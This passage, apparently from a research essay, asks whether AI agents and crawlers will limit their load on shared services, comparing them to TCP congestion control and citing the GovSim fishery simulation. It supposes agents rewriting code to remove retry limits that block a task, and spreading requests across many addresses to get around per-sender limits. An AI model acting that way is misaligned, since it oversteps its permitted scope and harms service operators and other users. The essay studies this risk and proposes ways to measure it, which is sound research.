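Website operators now rely less on asking bots to show restraint and more on enforcing limits and charging for access. Advocates of fair queuing and congestion charges wanted similar measures for the network.

Bots can sign their requests so that websites can check who sent them. The operator publishes a cryptographic key and signs each request with the matching secret key, and the website checks the signature against the published key. This stops another company's bot from using a trusted bot's name. A signature doesn't limit how many requests a bot sends, so the website still needs to set a limit for each sender. An unwelcome bot can also leave its requests unsigned and try to pass as a person's browser.

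Proof of work requires every visitor, including anonymous ones, to do some computation. Anubis, a program that many open-source projects installed in 2025, makes a visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before the site loads. The browser tries one number after another until a standard calculation gives a result that starts with enough zeros. Getting four zeros in base 16 takes about 65,000 tries on average. This delays one reader only briefly, but it is a real expense for a crawler that must solve the puzzle millions of times. In Zhang and colleagues' connection game, such a burden restored the limit on the damage from selfish senders. However, the puzzle can take longer on a reader's old phone than on a crawler's server.

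Cloudflare introduced a "pay per crawl" service in July 2025 that lets a website quote a crawler a price and deliver the page if the crawler agrees to pay. *terms.txt* proposes a protocol for consent and payment by AI agents. Like Briscoe's congestion allowance, such schemes need both sides to adopt them. They also usually charge for content, and a fixed price per page gives a crawler no reason to wait until the site is less busy.

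### A simulated fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language model agents share a lake of fish, a pasture or a limit on pollution. In the fishery, each agent decides every month how many tons to catch, the agents talk, and the remaining fish reproduce. If they take too much, the stock collapses for good. Most models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when a prompt led them to consider what would happen if everyone took as much as they did. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that large models could cooperate with or without this prompt, while smaller ones failed without it. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the fishery to test how assigned relationships affect cooperation in teams of three or five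 agents that all run the same model. The fishery is easier than a shared server in that the agents know who the others are, can negotiate, and will suffer from a collapse themselves. An agent that gets an error from a busy website usually can't tell who else is using it.

### The case for expecting restraint

Huang et al. and Google's engineers connect overload in networks with overload in services, but they wrote about ordinary programs. Extending the comparison to AI agents is an inference, and the conditions that supported restraint in TCP only partly apply to agents.

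The best reason to expect restraint is that only a few companies supply the models and tools behind most agents. They could make backoff and retry budgets the default, as Berkeley's programmers did with congestion control, and reach millions of users with one update. A supplier whose agents make up much of a service's traffic would also protect its own customers with these defaults, as a large TCP vendor would with congestion control. GitHub has an added reason to do this, because it sells a coding agent and runs the site where that agent works.

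Retrying can also cost an agent's owner more than resending a packet costs a TCP sender, because somebody pays for the computation each time a model reads an error message and chooses its next step. If each attempt costs one cent and the task is worth ten cents, twenty failed attempts cost twice what the task is worth. This applies only when the model itself makes each attempt, since a loop in ordinary code can retry thousands of times for almost nothing.

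Some services can also identify agents more easily than a router can identify a sender. An agent that changes code on GitHub works through an account, so GitHub can set one allowance for all of that account's sessions. Briscoe wanted providers to do much the same for customers.

### The case against it

TCP's defaults lasted partly because users did not know about them. An agent's owner, however, gives it instructions in ordinary language and can tell it to keep trying until it succeeds or to split a job among fifty helpers. In Qin and colleagues' simulations, adding one sentence to a prompt made a model-controlled flow more aggressive. An agent may also remove a limit when its owner intends no harm and does not know the limit exists. For example, an agent told to finish a task may rewrite the code that contains a retry limit if the limit is in its way.

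Christin and colleagues objected that automated agents may be more rational than people. This objection is stronger for software that can compare strategies and change its own tools than it was for TCP. If developers reward agents for completing tasks without penalising them for delaying other users, training may favour agents that keep sending requests, much as Aurora's reward favoured taking bandwidth from CUBIC. No one has yet measured how often this happens.

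The problem is worse on the open web, where visitors don't need accounts and an agent can easily spread its work across many addresses, each of which may stay within a reasonable request limit. Overload there also harms the sites more than the agents. A crawler with millions of other sites to visit can return to a slow small site later, whereas a coding agent that overloads GitHub can't finish its work.

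Finally, agents may have less spare capacity to rely on. Like many Internet providers, GitHub tried to add capacity before it ran out, but monthly commits (saved changes to code) rose from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion between April and August. A volunteer project can't buy millions of processor cores, so it would run out of capacity much sooner.

Restraint seems more likely on services where agents have accounts, need the service to keep working and get their software from a few suppliers. It seems least likely on small public websites, where crawlers bear little of the burden they create. These predictions are based on the history of TCP, BitTorrent and crawlers, and there is too little evidence about agents so far to confirm them.

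### What would settle it

A large service could test agents' restraint by returning an "overloaded" response to a small random sample of requests and recording how much each account's traffic fell over the following minutes. This resembles Floyd and Fall's test for unresponsive flows. The service would have to add up traffic across all of an owner's sessions, since an agent might slow down in one and speed up in another. Comparing agents with ordinary programs would show whether language models make any difference.

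A second measure, the number of attempts per distinct task, could come from records of real outages. If that ratio stays near one during an overload, clients are holding back. The ratio was probably far higher during GitHub's August outage, though a bug caused the extra attempts.

Neither measure would show what agents do when restraint puts them at a disadvantage. To test this, researchers could give agents with different owners a deadline and a shared tool that can't serve them all in time. Only some agents would have permission to edit their own retry code. Researchers should record how often agents remove limits from that code, whether doing so helps them finish, and how much it delays the others. If removing limits brings no advantage, self-interest may be enough to keep agents restrained. If it brings a large advantage and agents still leave the limits in place, their training or default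 instructions must be restraining them. Researchers could then check whether adding one line to a prompt is enough to make the agents remove the limits.
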